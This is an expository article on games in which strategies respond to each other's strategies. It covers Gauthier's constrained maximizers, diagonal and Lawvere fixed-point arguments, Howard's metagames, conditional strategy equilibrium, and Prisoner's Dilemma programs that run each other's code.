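# Games in which strategies depend on each other's strategies: constant rules, computable rules and programs that read programs

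## Why players cannot observe each other's whole strategy

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A game in its simplest form consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A strategy is a plan for what a player does in every situation that can arise in the game. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

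The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (c) or to defect (d). Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, uses the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff written first:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **c** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **d** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting gives 3 instead of 2, and against a defector it gives 1 instead of 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 2.

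Neither player in this game knows the other's choice when acting, so a strategy is just an action. Researchers in economics, philosophy and computer science have long studied what changes if the players can see each other's strategies first. The players might be people who read each other's intentions, delegates whose instructions refer to the other delegate's instructions, or computer programs that take each other's code as input. In each case, a strategy is a decision rule (a "rule" for short) that chooses an action in the ordinary game (the "base game") based on the opponent's rule. Such rules seem to make cooperation possible in a game played only once. But if a rule may respond in any way to the opponent's rule, no set contains all the rules, and a game can't be defined without a set of strategies. Any theory of mutually visible strategies must therefore restrict something, and the choice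 of restriction affects which outcomes can be equilibria.

### The conditional cooperator and the missing rules

Players might hope to cooperate by each adopting the rule "cooperate if the opponent has this same rule, and otherwise defect". Two players with this rule cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switches to any other rule faces defection and gets at most 1. As Wärneryd points out, part of the appeal is that nobody seems to need a list of the alternatives, since the rule prescribes defection against all of them.

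That reasoning is correct for any well-defined set of rules that includes the conditional cooperator, but it takes that set for granted. A Nash equilibrium requires each strategy to be the best of those available, so the claim that two conditional cooperators are in equilibrium has no definite meaning until someone specifies what else a player could have chosen.

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the best-known version of the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that a rational person would acquire a disposition to cooperate with people who share that disposition and to defect otherwise. He called such a person a constrained maximizer. The rival type is the straightforward maximizer, who always defects, as MacIntosh describes it in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989). The players are transparent, to use Sobel's term, meaning that each can see the other's disposition. Choosing a disposition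 is then itself a game. Two constrained maximizers get 2 each, and every other pairing ends in mutual defection, with 1 each. Both players being constrained is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches disposition drops from 2 to 1. Both being straightforward is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 1. However, being constrained never gives a lower payoff than being straightforward, and sometimes gives a higher one.

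Philosophers disagree about what a disposition of this kind is. MacIntosh distinguishes a permanent mechanism, such as a hard-wired trait or a strong habit, which produces cooperation whatever the person prefers at the time, from a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. He favours the preference reading because he thinks behaviour forced by a mechanism is neither rational nor voluntary. New preferences change the payoffs, so the players no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas a mechanism leaves the payoffs unchanged and adds an earlier choice of mechanism, as in a game between rules. MacIntosh worries that a player would want to drop the disposition as soon as it had won the other's cooperation. That problem does not arise in a game between rules, because the rule the opponent observes also determines the player's move.

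Wärneryd raises a different objection, which concerns the number of dispositions. With two possible opponents and two actions there are four ways to respond, and Gauthier's game has only two of them. The names of the two additional rules in this table are mere labels:

| Rule | Against a constrained maximizer | Against a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | c | d |
| Straightforward maximizer | d | d |
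| Unconditional cooperator | c | c |
| Reverser | d | c |

Once a player can also choose to be an unconditional cooperator or a reverser, the table no longer describes any of the four rules completely, because it has no columns for these new opponents. Adding the two columns does not solve the problem, because four possible opponents allow 2⁴ = 16 rules, and sixteen opponents allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536. At every step, the previous rules are incomplete again because they do not specify a move against the new ones.

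The verbal descriptions of the strategies do not always fill the gaps. "Always defect" covers every opponent, but "cooperate with those similarly disposed" leaves unclear who counts as similar, and the equilibrium can depend on the answer. Suppose that the constrained maximizer cooperates with the reverser. The reverser defects in return and earns 3, so a player facing a constrained maximizer would rather be a reverser, and mutual constraint is no longer an equilibrium. If the constrained maximizer instead defects against every rule except its own, mutual constraint remains an equilibrium whichever rules are added to the set. But the constrained maximizer then also defects against the unconditional cooperator, which is awkward for a disposition that Gauthier meant as a foundation for morality.

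### The equation for the set of rules

Does the enlargement ever come to an end? Suppose that it does, and call the finished set of rules S. Game theorists describe what a player knows by information sets, which are the situations that the player can tell apart. A pure strategy, meaning one without randomisation, assigns an action to each information set. A player who observes exactly which strategy the opponent has chosen can tell apart exactly the opponent's strategies, and so has one information set for each of them. In a symmetric game for two players, where both have the same set A of actions, the set of information sets is therefore S itself, and Wärneryd arrives at the equation

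S = { s | s : S → A }.

Under this equation, S must be the set of all functions from S to A. A fixpoint strategy set is a set whose members are exactly the admissible functions from that set to the actions. The equation is the case in which every function is admissible.

The equation has no solution if A contains two or more actions. The proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Let s(t) be the action that rule s plays against rule t, so that s(s) is the action s plays against a copy of itself. Define a new function s′ by choosing, for each s in S, an action s′(s) that differs from s(s). This is always possible because A contains at least two actions. Since s′ is a function from S to A, the equation implies that s′ is in S. But s′ differs from every s in S in its response to s, so it is not in S, which contradicts the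 equation.

In Gauthier's game, for example, constrained maximizers cooperate with each other and straightforward maximizers defect against each other. Reversing both responses gives a rule, called the reverser, that defects against constrained maximizers and cooperates with straightforward ones.

Forbidding mirror matches, in which a rule meets its own copy, would not solve the problem. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, sets out the diagonal argument for plain sets and functions and shows that the changed entries need not lie on the diagonal, as long as the new function differs from each function on the list for at least one input. In Gauthier's game, the new rule can differ from the constrained maximizer in its response to a straightforward one, and from the straightforward maximizer in its response to a constrained one.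 Both of the original responses are d, and changing them to c gives the unconditional cooperator, the other rule that the game left out.

For finite sets, counting gives the same result and shows how many functions are missing. There are 2ⁿ functions from a set of n rules to a set of two actions, and 2ⁿ is larger than n for every n. Ten rules, for example, allow 1,024 ways of responding to them. The result also holds for infinite sets, because the earlier proof does not depend on S being finite. If the rules form an endless list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there are too many functions on them to fit in any such list.

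A game with a single action a is the exception. Its solution is the set containing one rule s, with s(s) = a. An asymmetric game also has a solution if one player has only one action. That player then has a single rule, and the other player has one rule for each of their actions. If both players have at least two actions, no solution exists, because each player would need more rules than the other has.

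Read literally, the equation also requires functions that belong to their own domain, which standard set theory forbids even in the one-action case. Treating the members of S as labels, each of which stands for a function from S to A, avoids this problem. The labels could be names, contracts or pieces of program text, and two of them may stand for the same function. The proof still applies, since it shows that some function has no label. Writing strategies down as texts therefore does not by itself remove the obstacle identified by the proof.

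In *Observable Strategies*, an earlier draft with the same proof, Wärneryd (2009) writes that, from a strictly logical point of view, "there cannot be such games". He does not claim to be the first to see the difficulty, and refers to earlier remarks by the game theorists Ken Binmore and Ariel Rubinstein.

### Lawvere's theorem

The proof above allows every function. Most of the interesting theories allow only some functions, such as those a computer can calculate, and for these we need to know which features of the proof are essential. The mathematician F. William Lawvere identified these features in 1969 in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (reprinted as Lawvere 2006), which presents the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski as cases of a single fixed point theorem.

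A fixed point of a map α from A to A is an action a with α(a) = a. Evaluation takes two rules s and t and returns s(t), the action that s plays against t. For rules, the theorem is that if every admissible function from rules to actions is the behaviour of some rule, and evaluation is itself admissible, then every admissible map from A to A has a fixed point.

The proof takes a few lines. Let α be any admissible map from A to A, and consider the function

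g(t) = α(t(t)),

which looks up what the opponent t plays against its own copy and then applies α to the result. It consists of copying t, evaluating and applying α. If each of these steps is admissible and admissible steps can follow one another, g is admissible too. By assumption some rule r behaves like g, so that r(t) = α(t(t)) for every t. Now let r meet itself. Putting r in place of t gives r(r) = α(r(r)), and so the action r(r) is a fixed point of α.

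In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the map that swaps c and d has no fixed point. A complete set of rules with admissible evaluation is therefore impossible wherever this swap is admissible. The same holds for any larger set of actions if all maps are allowed, because every set with more than one element has a map to itself with no fixed point (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010, *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*). The impossibility for unrestricted functions thus follows from the contrapositive of the theorem.

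Lawvere's formulation is more general than the set-theoretic one. He works with categories, which are collections of objects together with the admissible maps between them. One version of the theorem requires only that pairs of objects can be formed. It does not need an object that contains all the functions from rules to actions, which is useful for games in which the rules are texts and no such object is available. Yanofsky adds that the proof needs only functions built like g to be represented, not the full assumption of completeness. Even a modest set of rules is therefore impossible if it must contain a rule that, against each member of the set, does the opposite of what that member does against itself.

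The problem remains if players have beliefs about each other instead of observing each other. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler studied models in which each state of one player's mind specifies which states of the other's mind that player thinks possible. A state "assumes" a property if the states the player thinks possible are exactly those with the property. No such model can be complete, because there is always a property, expressible in the model's own first-order language (the ordinary language of "and", "not" and "for all"), that no state assumes. The original argument uses a statement about two people, of the form "Ann believes that Bob assumes that ...", so it looked different from the familiar paradoxes about one person. Abramsky and Zvesper restate it as a fixed point lemma and reduce it to Lawvere's.

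### Where the argument can be blocked

The theorem derives the contradiction from a few assumptions, so giving up one of them may yield a consistent game. The most direct way is to allow fewer functions. If only constant functions are allowed, so that a rule plays the same action against everybody, the equation has a solution with one rule for each action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these rules are "always cooperate" and "always defect". The diagonal function would have to defect against the first and cooperate with the second, so it is not constant and therefore not allowed. Yanofsky notes more generally that sets with additional structure have fewer functions between them if one counts only the functions that respect the structure.

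However, reducing the number of admissible functions is not enough. If they include self-evaluation, which takes t to t(t), and a swap may follow it, they also include the diagonal function. A complete set whose rules may apply the swap must therefore exclude self-evaluation from the admissible functions.

Computation offers a natural reason for doing so. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. One can write the table as a finite string, called the machine's description, and give that string to another machine as input. A machine halts on an input if it eventually stops, and some machines run forever on some inputs. Alan Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every description and every input, whether the run will halt. The proof is again diagonal. If such a machine existed,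 one could use it to build a second machine that reads a description, determines whether the machine described halts on its own description, and then runs forever if it does and stops if it does not. Given its own description, the second machine would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so the first machine cannot exist.

In a game, a program may therefore be unable to find out what its opponent does. It can run the opponent's code, but the run may never end. Evaluation is then a partial function, one that gives no value for some pairs of programs, so a rule that must always choose an action cannot in general rely on it. The function "do the opposite of what t does against itself" may be well defined on some set of programs even though no program in the set behaves that way. Wärneryd cites the use of computable functions as one existing way to obtain a valid set.

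One can also keep evaluation and enlarge the set of outcomes so that the admissible maps have fixed points. If a rule answers with a probability p of cooperating instead of a definite action, the swap takes p to 1 − p and leaves one half unchanged. Adding probabilities is not enough by itself, because the response "cooperate for certain if p is at most one half, and otherwise defect for certain" jumps at one half and has no fixed point. If only continuous maps (those without jumps) are admissible, there is always a fixed point, because every continuous map from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself has one.

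"No action" is another possible addition, for programs that never halt. It also requires a restriction on the maps. Yanofsky's discussion of the liar paradox shows why: if we call "this sentence is false" meaningless, the paradox returns with "this sentence is false or meaningless". The corresponding map in a game sends c to d and sends both d and "no action" to c, so it has no fixed point. But a machine cannot compute this map in general, because it would have to detect that another machine will never halt. If a machine produces an action while still waiting for an answer, it must produce the same action whatever the answer is. Maps that obey this condition always have a fixed point: either "no action" maps to itself, or it maps to some action that maps to itself.

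In logic, Abramsky and Zvesper describe a related way to avoid the contradiction. If the truth values form a complete lattice (an order in which every collection of values has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound) and every definable operation preserves the order, then each operation has a fixed point by the Knaster-Tarski theorem. This excludes negation, which reverses the order, and helps to explain why Brandenburger and Keisler could construct a complete belief model for a language without negation. In all these cases the fixed points remove the contradiction, but showing that a complete set of rules exists takes a separate construction.

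Wärneryd drops the remaining assumption, that players see everything, but still allows every function from what a player observes to an action. If a player learns only which of several classes the opponent's rule belongs to, a strategy is a function from classes to actions, so two classes and two actions give four strategies. Wärneryd fixes the classes first and then sorts the strategies into them, so the set of strategies never has to contain all the functions on itself. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* also finds complete transparency of decision procedures inconsistent and proposes a partial transparency under which players can still cooperate conditionally.

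## Constant rules and rules built in levels

The simplest consistent set of rules contains only constant functions, one for each action. Wärneryd writes the equation for this case as

S = { s | s is a constant function from S to A }.

A constant function is determined by the one action it returns, so we can build a solution with one label for each action. The label for action a returns a against every label. These labels represent exactly the constant functions on the set of labels.

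If one player uses the constant rule for action a and the other uses the constant rule for action b, they play a and b. The game between constant rules is therefore the base game with new names for the actions, and it has the same equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, with both players using "always defect".

The players in this game see each other's rules. A player facing "always cooperate" knows that the opponent will cooperate, but can't use this knowledge, because a constant rule plays the same action against every opponent. With two constant rules and two actions, there are four functions from the opponent's rule to an action. Requiring a constant rule keeps two of them and excludes the two that respond to the opponent, which are to cooperate only with "always cooperate" and to cooperate only with "always defect". With three actions, it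 keeps 3 functions out of 27. Cooperation between visible rules depends on treating a defector worse than a cooperator, which no constant rule can do.

### From majorant and minorant games to metagames

A less drastic restriction lets rules respond only to things that are already well defined, such as the opponent's action in the base game. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) to analyse zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They compared each game with a minorant game, in which player 1 moves first and player 2 replies knowing that move, and a majorant game, in which the order is reversed. The names refer to player 1's prospects, which are no better in the minorant game than in the original, and no worse in the majorant game. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and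 player 1 wins one unit if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The original game is worth 0 to both players, but player 1 gets −1 in the minorant game and +1 in the majorant game.

The player who moves second in these variants chooses a function from the opponent's actions to their own. Nigel Howard generalized this step in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). Wärneryd traces Howard's inspiration to the majorant and minorant games. In Howard's definition, which Marinoff quotes in *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the metagame kG is the game that would exist if player k chose a strategy in game G knowing the others' strategies. Since kG is itself a game, one can apply the same step to it.

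Let player 2 take the first step in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 2 now has four rules, one for each way of responding to c and d. "Match" copies player 1's action and "oppose" does the opposite. Player 1 still chooses an action, and the payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | always c | match | oppose | always d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **c** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **d** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

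Cooperation would require player 1 to choose c and player 2 to choose "match" or "always c". But against c, player 2 gets 3 from "always d" and only 2 from either of those. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is d and "always d", which again gives each player 1.

The same table describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players move in turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, David Hume discussed such a case long before game theory existed. A farmer whose corn ripens a day after his neighbour's refuses to help with the neighbour's harvest, because he expects no help in return once the neighbour's corn is in. Choosing the first mover at random doesn't lead to cooperation either. Each player then needs a first move and a reply to each of the other's two possible first moves, which gives eight strategies. In the only equilibrium of the eight-by-eight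 game, both players defect whether they move first or second.

### A cooperative equilibrium at the second level

Player 1 can now respond to player 2's four rules with any of the 2⁴ = 16 functions from these rules to the two actions. We can write each function as four letters giving player 1's action against "always c", "match", "oppose" and "always d", in that order. For instance, the rule dcdd cooperates with "match" and defects against the other three.

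The players find the outcome in two steps. Player 1's rule looks at player 2's rule and returns an action, and player 2's rule then responds to that action. If player 1 has dcdd and player 2 has "match", player 1's rule returns c against "match", and "match" answers c with c. Both players cooperate. The full table has sixteen rows, of which these four are enough to show how it works:

| Player 1's rule | always c | match | oppose | always d |
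|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dcdd** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **ccdd** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **dddd** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **cccc** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

The pair of dcdd and "match" is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching. Against "match", each of player 1's fifteen other rules returns either c, which still gives player 1 2, or d, which gives 1. Against dcdd, player 2 gets 2 from "match", 1 from "always d" and 0 from either of the other two rules.

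To find all the equilibria in pure strategies, we can go through player 2's rules one at a time:

- If player 2 uses "always c" or "oppose", player 1's best response is d, which leaves player 2 with 0. Player 2 would get at least 1 from "match", so there is no equilibrium here.
- If player 2 uses "match", player 1 must answer it with c. Player 1's rule must also answer "oppose" and "always d" with d, because player 2 would otherwise switch to one of them and get 3. The answer to "always c" may be either action, since player 2 gets no more than 2 from it in any case. The equilibrium rules for player 1 are dcdd and ccdd.
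- If player 2 uses "always d", player 1 must answer with d, and player 2 gets 1. Player 1's rule must then defect against the other three rules as well, because a single c would let player 2 switch and get at least 2. That leaves only dddd.

There are three equilibria, two with mutual cooperation and one with mutual defection. Marinoff argues for the first cooperative one because dcdd gives player 1 the highest possible payoff against every rule player 2 might choose. He calls this property "set-theoretic dominance" and holds that dcdd is not weakly dominant, but by the usual definition it is, because no other rule ever gives player 1 more and each gives less against at least one of player 2's rules. If player 2 expects player 1 to use dcdd, the best response is "match". The defecting equilibrium requires player 1 to use dddd, which is never better than dcdd and gives 1 against "match", where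 dcdd gives 2.

Cooperation appears at the second level and not at the first because only at the second does player 1 see player 2's rule before acting. By choosing "match", player 2 in effect promises to do whatever player 1 does, which leaves player 1 to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At the first level, player 1 can't respond to the rule, so player 2 gains nothing by choosing "match" over "always d".

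### Why the levels never meet

At the next level, player 2 can assign an action to each of player 1's sixteen rules in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. But player 1's rules take one of the four earlier rules as input, so each action here must stand for the rule that always plays it. Howard's definition instead allows player 2 to respond to each of the sixteen rules with any of the four earlier rules, which gives 4¹⁶ = 4,294,967,296 possibilities.

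Every level is well defined because its rules respond only to rules defined at the previous level. Suppose player 2's third-level rule answers dcdd with "match". Then dcdd answers "match" with c, "match" answers c with c, and evaluation ends. At any given level, evaluation reaches the base game in a fixed number of steps.

Going up a level also preserves the equilibria already found. Suppose two strategies are in equilibrium and one player moves up, so that this player can now respond to the other's strategy. The player can keep the old strategy by using the constant function that always returns it. No other function does better, because against the other player's equilibrium strategy it returns a strategy that was already available, and none of those is better. The other player faces the same strategy as before and has no reason to switch. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium outcome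 at every level from the second upwards, as Howard observed, but so is mutual defection.

The hierarchy avoids two problems that arise when rules respond to each other directly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player tries to do the same as the other, while the other tries to do the opposite, so no pair of actions satisfies both. If each tries to copy the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, and nothing determines which will happen. In Howard's games, one player always responds to something simpler than the other does, so neither problem can arise.

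A drawback of building rules in levels is that no level contains rules about its own level. The rule "cooperate if the opponent has this same rule" appears nowhere in the hierarchy, because it would have to be one of its own possible inputs. The cooperative equilibria are asymmetric for the same reason, even though the Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric. Player 1 needs a rule such as dcdd, and player 2 needs "match".

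Combining all the finite levels still does not give a complete set of rules. Suppose we put all their rules into one set and let each rule defect against any opponent outside its original list of inputs, leaving the two plain actions c and d unchanged. Every rule except plain c then defects against its own copy, so the diagonal function defects against plain c and cooperates with every other rule. No rule in the set does this, because each responding rule defects against all opponents from sufficiently high levels and each plain action treats every opponent alike. One could add the missing functions as a further level above all the finite ones, but the diagonal argument would then apply to the enlarged set. The same endless enlargement that rules out a complete set of rules gives Howard's construction its endless sequence of separate games.

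### Does a metagame solve the original game?

Scholars disagreed in the 1960s and 1970s about whether cooperation in the metagame gives anyone a reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma for years, thought that Howard had found something important. According to J. V. Howard (1988), who is not the inventor of metagames, Rapoport had put forward a different argument for cooperation in 1966. He argued that two rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each should choose the action that is better if both choose it. Rapoport did not press this argument strongly and later supported the metagame analysis. Marinoff reports that Rapoport was impressed because the second-level game reconciles individual rationality (pursuing one's own payoff) with collective rationality (making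 the choice that is best if everybody makes it). Rapoport also thought that the result needed to be translated into a social context.

Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, denied that metagame theory solves the paradox as long as the players are individually rational. Both still do better if both act irrationally. Nigel Howard's reply, *Prisoner's dilemma* (1976), presents cooperation as an equilibrium of an extended form of the metagame and calls the solution descriptive, not normative. On this reading, the theory identifies outcomes that can be stable between people who take each other's reactions into account, but does not prescribe what a prisoner should do.

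The critics have the stronger argument about the original game. In the metagame, player 1 has no reason to defect against "match" because player 2 would then defect too. In the original game, player 2 acts without seeing player 1's action, so player 1 cannot change what player 2 does. Defecting gives player 1 one unit more whether player 2 cooperates or not. A prisoner who has to act without seeing the other's action also cannot carry out "match". A defender might answer that a conditional plan does not require knowing what the opponent has chosen, just as a chess player can plan a reply to every move before the opponent makes one. But the chess player will see the move before having to carry out the plan.

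This objection does not apply to the descriptive reading, but that reading predicts little. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every level, so the theory allows both of the disputed outcomes. Predicting cooperation would require a reason to expect players to avoid dominated rules such as dddd, and evidence that they think in terms of each other's rules at all.

Marinoff proposes an experiment that would bear on the second point. Three groups, each of a hundred pairs of people with no knowledge of game theory, would play the Prisoner's Dilemma anonymously. All would hear a lecture on the dilemma. The second group would also learn about the metagame solution before playing, and the third would learn about it only between its first and second rounds. If the solution promotes cooperation, the second group should cooperate more than the first, and the third should change its behaviour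 after learning about it. Marinoff had not run the experiment and saw no guarantee of this result. A prisoner who believes that the argument has persuaded the other to cooperate may take the opportunity to defect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems that remain even when players can see each other's intentions. First, the players must somehow decide which level to play at and who gets which role. If both choose dcdd, neither has supplied a rule of the kind that dcdd responds to, and if both choose "match", each waits for the other to act. Second, player 1 has no clear reason to trust the promise in "match", because once player 1 has cooperated, player 2 gets 3 by breaking the promise and only 2 by keeping it. The second problem disappears if player 2's rule is a binding contract or a machine that acts without further instructions, as in Peter Danielson's simulations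 of programs that play each other. A second-level metagame then accurately describes the situation, provided that something also settles who moves at which level.

### Rules that respond to actions on both sides

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) removes the unequal roles by letting every player choose a function from the other players' actions to their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then have the four rules that only player 2 had at Howard's first level. The set of rules is finite and does not refer to itself, because the inputs are actions. But each player's action now depends on the other's, so the outcome must be a fixed point of the pair of rules: a pair of actions in which each player's action is their rule's response to the other's action.

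The two awkward cases that Howard's levels exclude return here. "Match" against "oppose" has no fixed point, and "match" against "match" has two. Bastianello and Ismail deal with both by definition. A pair of rules counts as an agreement if it has a fixed point that is at least as good for every player as any other fixed point, and the players then receive the payoffs of that outcome. Otherwise the pair is a disagreement and everyone gets 0, which can never be better than an agreement because the base game has no negative payoffs. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the definition gives this table:

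| | always c | match | oppose | always d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always c** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **match** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **oppose** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **always d** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players who both use "match" are in equilibrium. A player who switches to "always c" still gets 2, one who switches to "always d" gets 1, and one who switches to "oppose" causes a disagreement and gets 0. The only other equilibrium in pure strategies has both players using "always d". A conditional strategy equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game of this kind. Here, both players can cooperate in such an equilibrium by using the same rule.

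The result depends on how the definition treats multiple fixed points. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points of "match" against "match", and the definition selects cooperation because both players prefer it. If an agreement required a single fixed point, as Bastianello and Ismail's definition for randomised strategies does, two players with "match" would get 0 and the Prisoner's Dilemma would have no cooperative equilibrium in pure strategies. Someone, such as a mediator who receives both rules, must therefore find the fixed points and choose among them. The rules cannot do this by reacting to each other, since each needs the other's action before it can produce its own.

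For two players, Bastianello and Ismail prove that an outcome of the base game can arise in equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least their maximin payoff, the most they can guarantee by choosing a single action. They call this a folk theorem, the usual name for results showing that a wide range of payoffs can occur in equilibrium. The proof gives each player a rule that plays the agreed action if the other player does, and otherwise picks the response that is worst for the other player, so a player who deviates gets at most their maximin payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the maximin payoff is 1, which a player guarantees by defecting, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection can arise in equilibrium but one-sided defection cannot.

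Every game with finitely many players and actions has a conditional strategy equilibrium in pure strategies. With four or more players, however, Bastianello and Ismail find that any outcome can be supported, even one that gives a player less than that player could guarantee in the base game. The rules can be arranged so that no single player can move the group to another fixed point, and anyone who deviates gets 0. This result depends on the disagreement payoff, and it is unclear what would impose that payoff on a player who could simply take an action in the base game. Bastianello and Ismail also consider a milder version, in which a disagreement gives each player an average over certain outcomes instead of 0, and prove that an equilibrium in pure strategies still exists in every two-player game.

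A player's action also gives less information than the rule that produced it. "Match" treats "always c" and another "match" the same, because both cooperate with it. Howard's dcdd distinguishes between them and earns 3 instead of 2 by defecting against "always c".

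## Computable and definable rules: in what sense the set exists

Computation suggests a milder restriction than constant rules or levels: a rule may respond to the opponent's rule in any way that a Turing machine can carry out. Wärneryd writes the equation for this case as

S = { s | s is a Turing-computable function from S into A }

and gives a one-sentence reason why S exists, which is that there are only countably many Turing machines. A set is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Turing machines are countable because each has a finite description, and one can list all finite strings of symbols by length, and alphabetically within each length.

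Countability solves the problem of having too many functions. But a Turing machine reads strings, so "a computable function from S" means nothing until the members of S have names that a machine can read. The names could be arbitrary numbers or programs. A program is a text that a machine can run, and the function it computes is the resulting assignment of outputs to inputs. Many programs compute the same function, since one can always add instructions that do nothing. Whether S exists depends on whether its members are programs or functions, and on whether programs may run forever.

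### Functions with numbers as names

Wärneryd's sentence is correct if the members of S are functions and their names are numbers. The computable functions from the natural numbers to actions are those for which some machine halts on every number with the right action. There are infinitely many of them, since "cooperate only with number k" is a different function for each k, but only countably many, since there are only countably many machines. One can therefore match them one to one with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If fₙ is the function matched with n, and n is its name, then the names stand for exactly the computable functions from names to actions, as the equation requires. When rule m meets rule n, one player takes the action fₘ(n) and the other takes fₙ(m), so every pair of rules has a definite outcome.

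However, evaluation is not computable under any such matching. Suppose a machine could take any two numbers m and n and return fₘ(n). We could then build a second machine that takes n, finds fₙ(n) and returns a different action. The second machine halts on every number, so it computes one of the listed functions, say fₖ. But then fₖ(k) would differ from itself, which is impossible. We should expect this from Lawvere's theorem, since a complete set of rules cannot have admissible evaluation when the swap is admissible.

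A player in this game can see the number of the opponent's rule but has no general method for finding out what the rule does. The matching of numbers to functions is also arbitrary, and it affects the equilibria. Under one matching, f₀ cooperates with 0 and defects against every other number, so rule 0 is a conditional cooperator and two players who both choose it are in equilibrium. Under another, no number names the function that cooperates with that number alone. (If a matching contains such numbers, moving each of their functions to another number removes them.) Both matchings satisfy the equation, so counting Turing machines shows that a solution exists but doesn't determine which game the players are in.

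### Programs that must halt against each other

Players who show each other their code have more to work with than a number, because they can run the code. Suppose, then, that the members of S are programs and that each must produce an action against every other member and against its own copy. If S is to contain every program that can do this, it must satisfy the condition

S = the set of all programs that halt with an action on every member of S.

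No set satisfies this condition. The proof uses a diagonal program, diag. Given a text e, diag runs e on e and returns a different action from the one e returned.

Suppose some set S satisfies the condition. Each member e of S halts with an action on every member of S, including e itself. So diag also halts with an action on every member of S, and by the condition diag belongs to S. Then diag must halt on its own text with an action that differs from itself. This is impossible, so no set satisfies the condition.

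When given its own text, diag never answers, because it starts a run of diag on diag, which starts another, and so on. The argument is a variant of Turing's proof about halting, with membership of S in place of a machine that predicts halting. The argument doesn't apply to the numbered functions. Their diagonal function exists, but no machine computes it, because no machine can get from a number to the behaviour of the function it names. When the names are programs, a universal machine can do this, since Turing showed that a single machine can imitate any program's run on any input step by step.

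One might settle for a set that is as large as possible. It can be built by going through all programs in some order and keeping each one that halts with an action on itself and on every program kept so far, provided they all halt with an action on it. Any two programs in the set then halt on each other, and no other program can be added without losing this property. However, diag halts on every member and is not in the set. The result also depends on the order. For example, if the first two programs are "always defect" and a program that runs forever when it reads the text of "always defect" and otherwise defects, whichever comes first keeps the other out.

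### Programs that may run forever

Another option is to admit every program and accept that some pairs produce no action. Each program then computes a partial function from programs to actions, and every computable partial function of this kind has a program in S. Evaluation is also computable as a partial function, since the universal machine returns the right action if there is one and otherwise runs forever. Completeness and computable evaluation are now compatible. The program diag belongs to S, but this causes no contradiction because diag never halts on itself and so produces no action that would have to differ from itself.

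A game still needs payoffs for every pair of strategies, so we must specify what happens when a program doesn't halt. For example, a program might run the opponent on the opponent's own text and copy the resulting action. It cooperates with "always cooperate" and defects against "always defect", but two copies of it playing each other run forever. The two players then get 1 each if failing to halt counts as defecting, and 2 each if it counts as cooperating.

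A third convention, which gives both players 0 whenever either program fails to halt, makes some very unequal outcomes stable. Suppose player 1 submits "always cooperate", and player 2 submits a program that defects against that text and runs forever on any other. Player 1 gets 0 and would also get 0 with any other program. Player 2 gets 3, the highest payoff in the game. Neither can gain by switching, so one-sided defection is an equilibrium. If failing to halt counted as defecting, one-sided defection could not be an equilibrium, because player 1 could get at least 1 by always defecting.

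No referee could apply any of these conventions in every case, because Turing's result means there is no general way to tell a program that never halts from one that is just slow.

The logician Dana Scott found a corresponding solution for functions rather than texts, so two rules with the same behaviour are the same rule. He was looking for a model of the lambda calculus, a formal language in which any expression can be applied to any other, including itself. *Reflexive object*, an entry in the online category theory encyclopedia nLab, explains that among plain sets, only a set with one element can contain all the functions from itself to itself. It adds that Scott avoided this size problem by using ordered sets and allowing only continuous functions. For rules, the order measures how much has been settled. "No action" is below both c and d, and one rule is below another if the second gives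 the same action wherever the first gives one. A function is continuous if settling more of the input never changes an answer already given and each answer depends on only a finite amount of information about the input.

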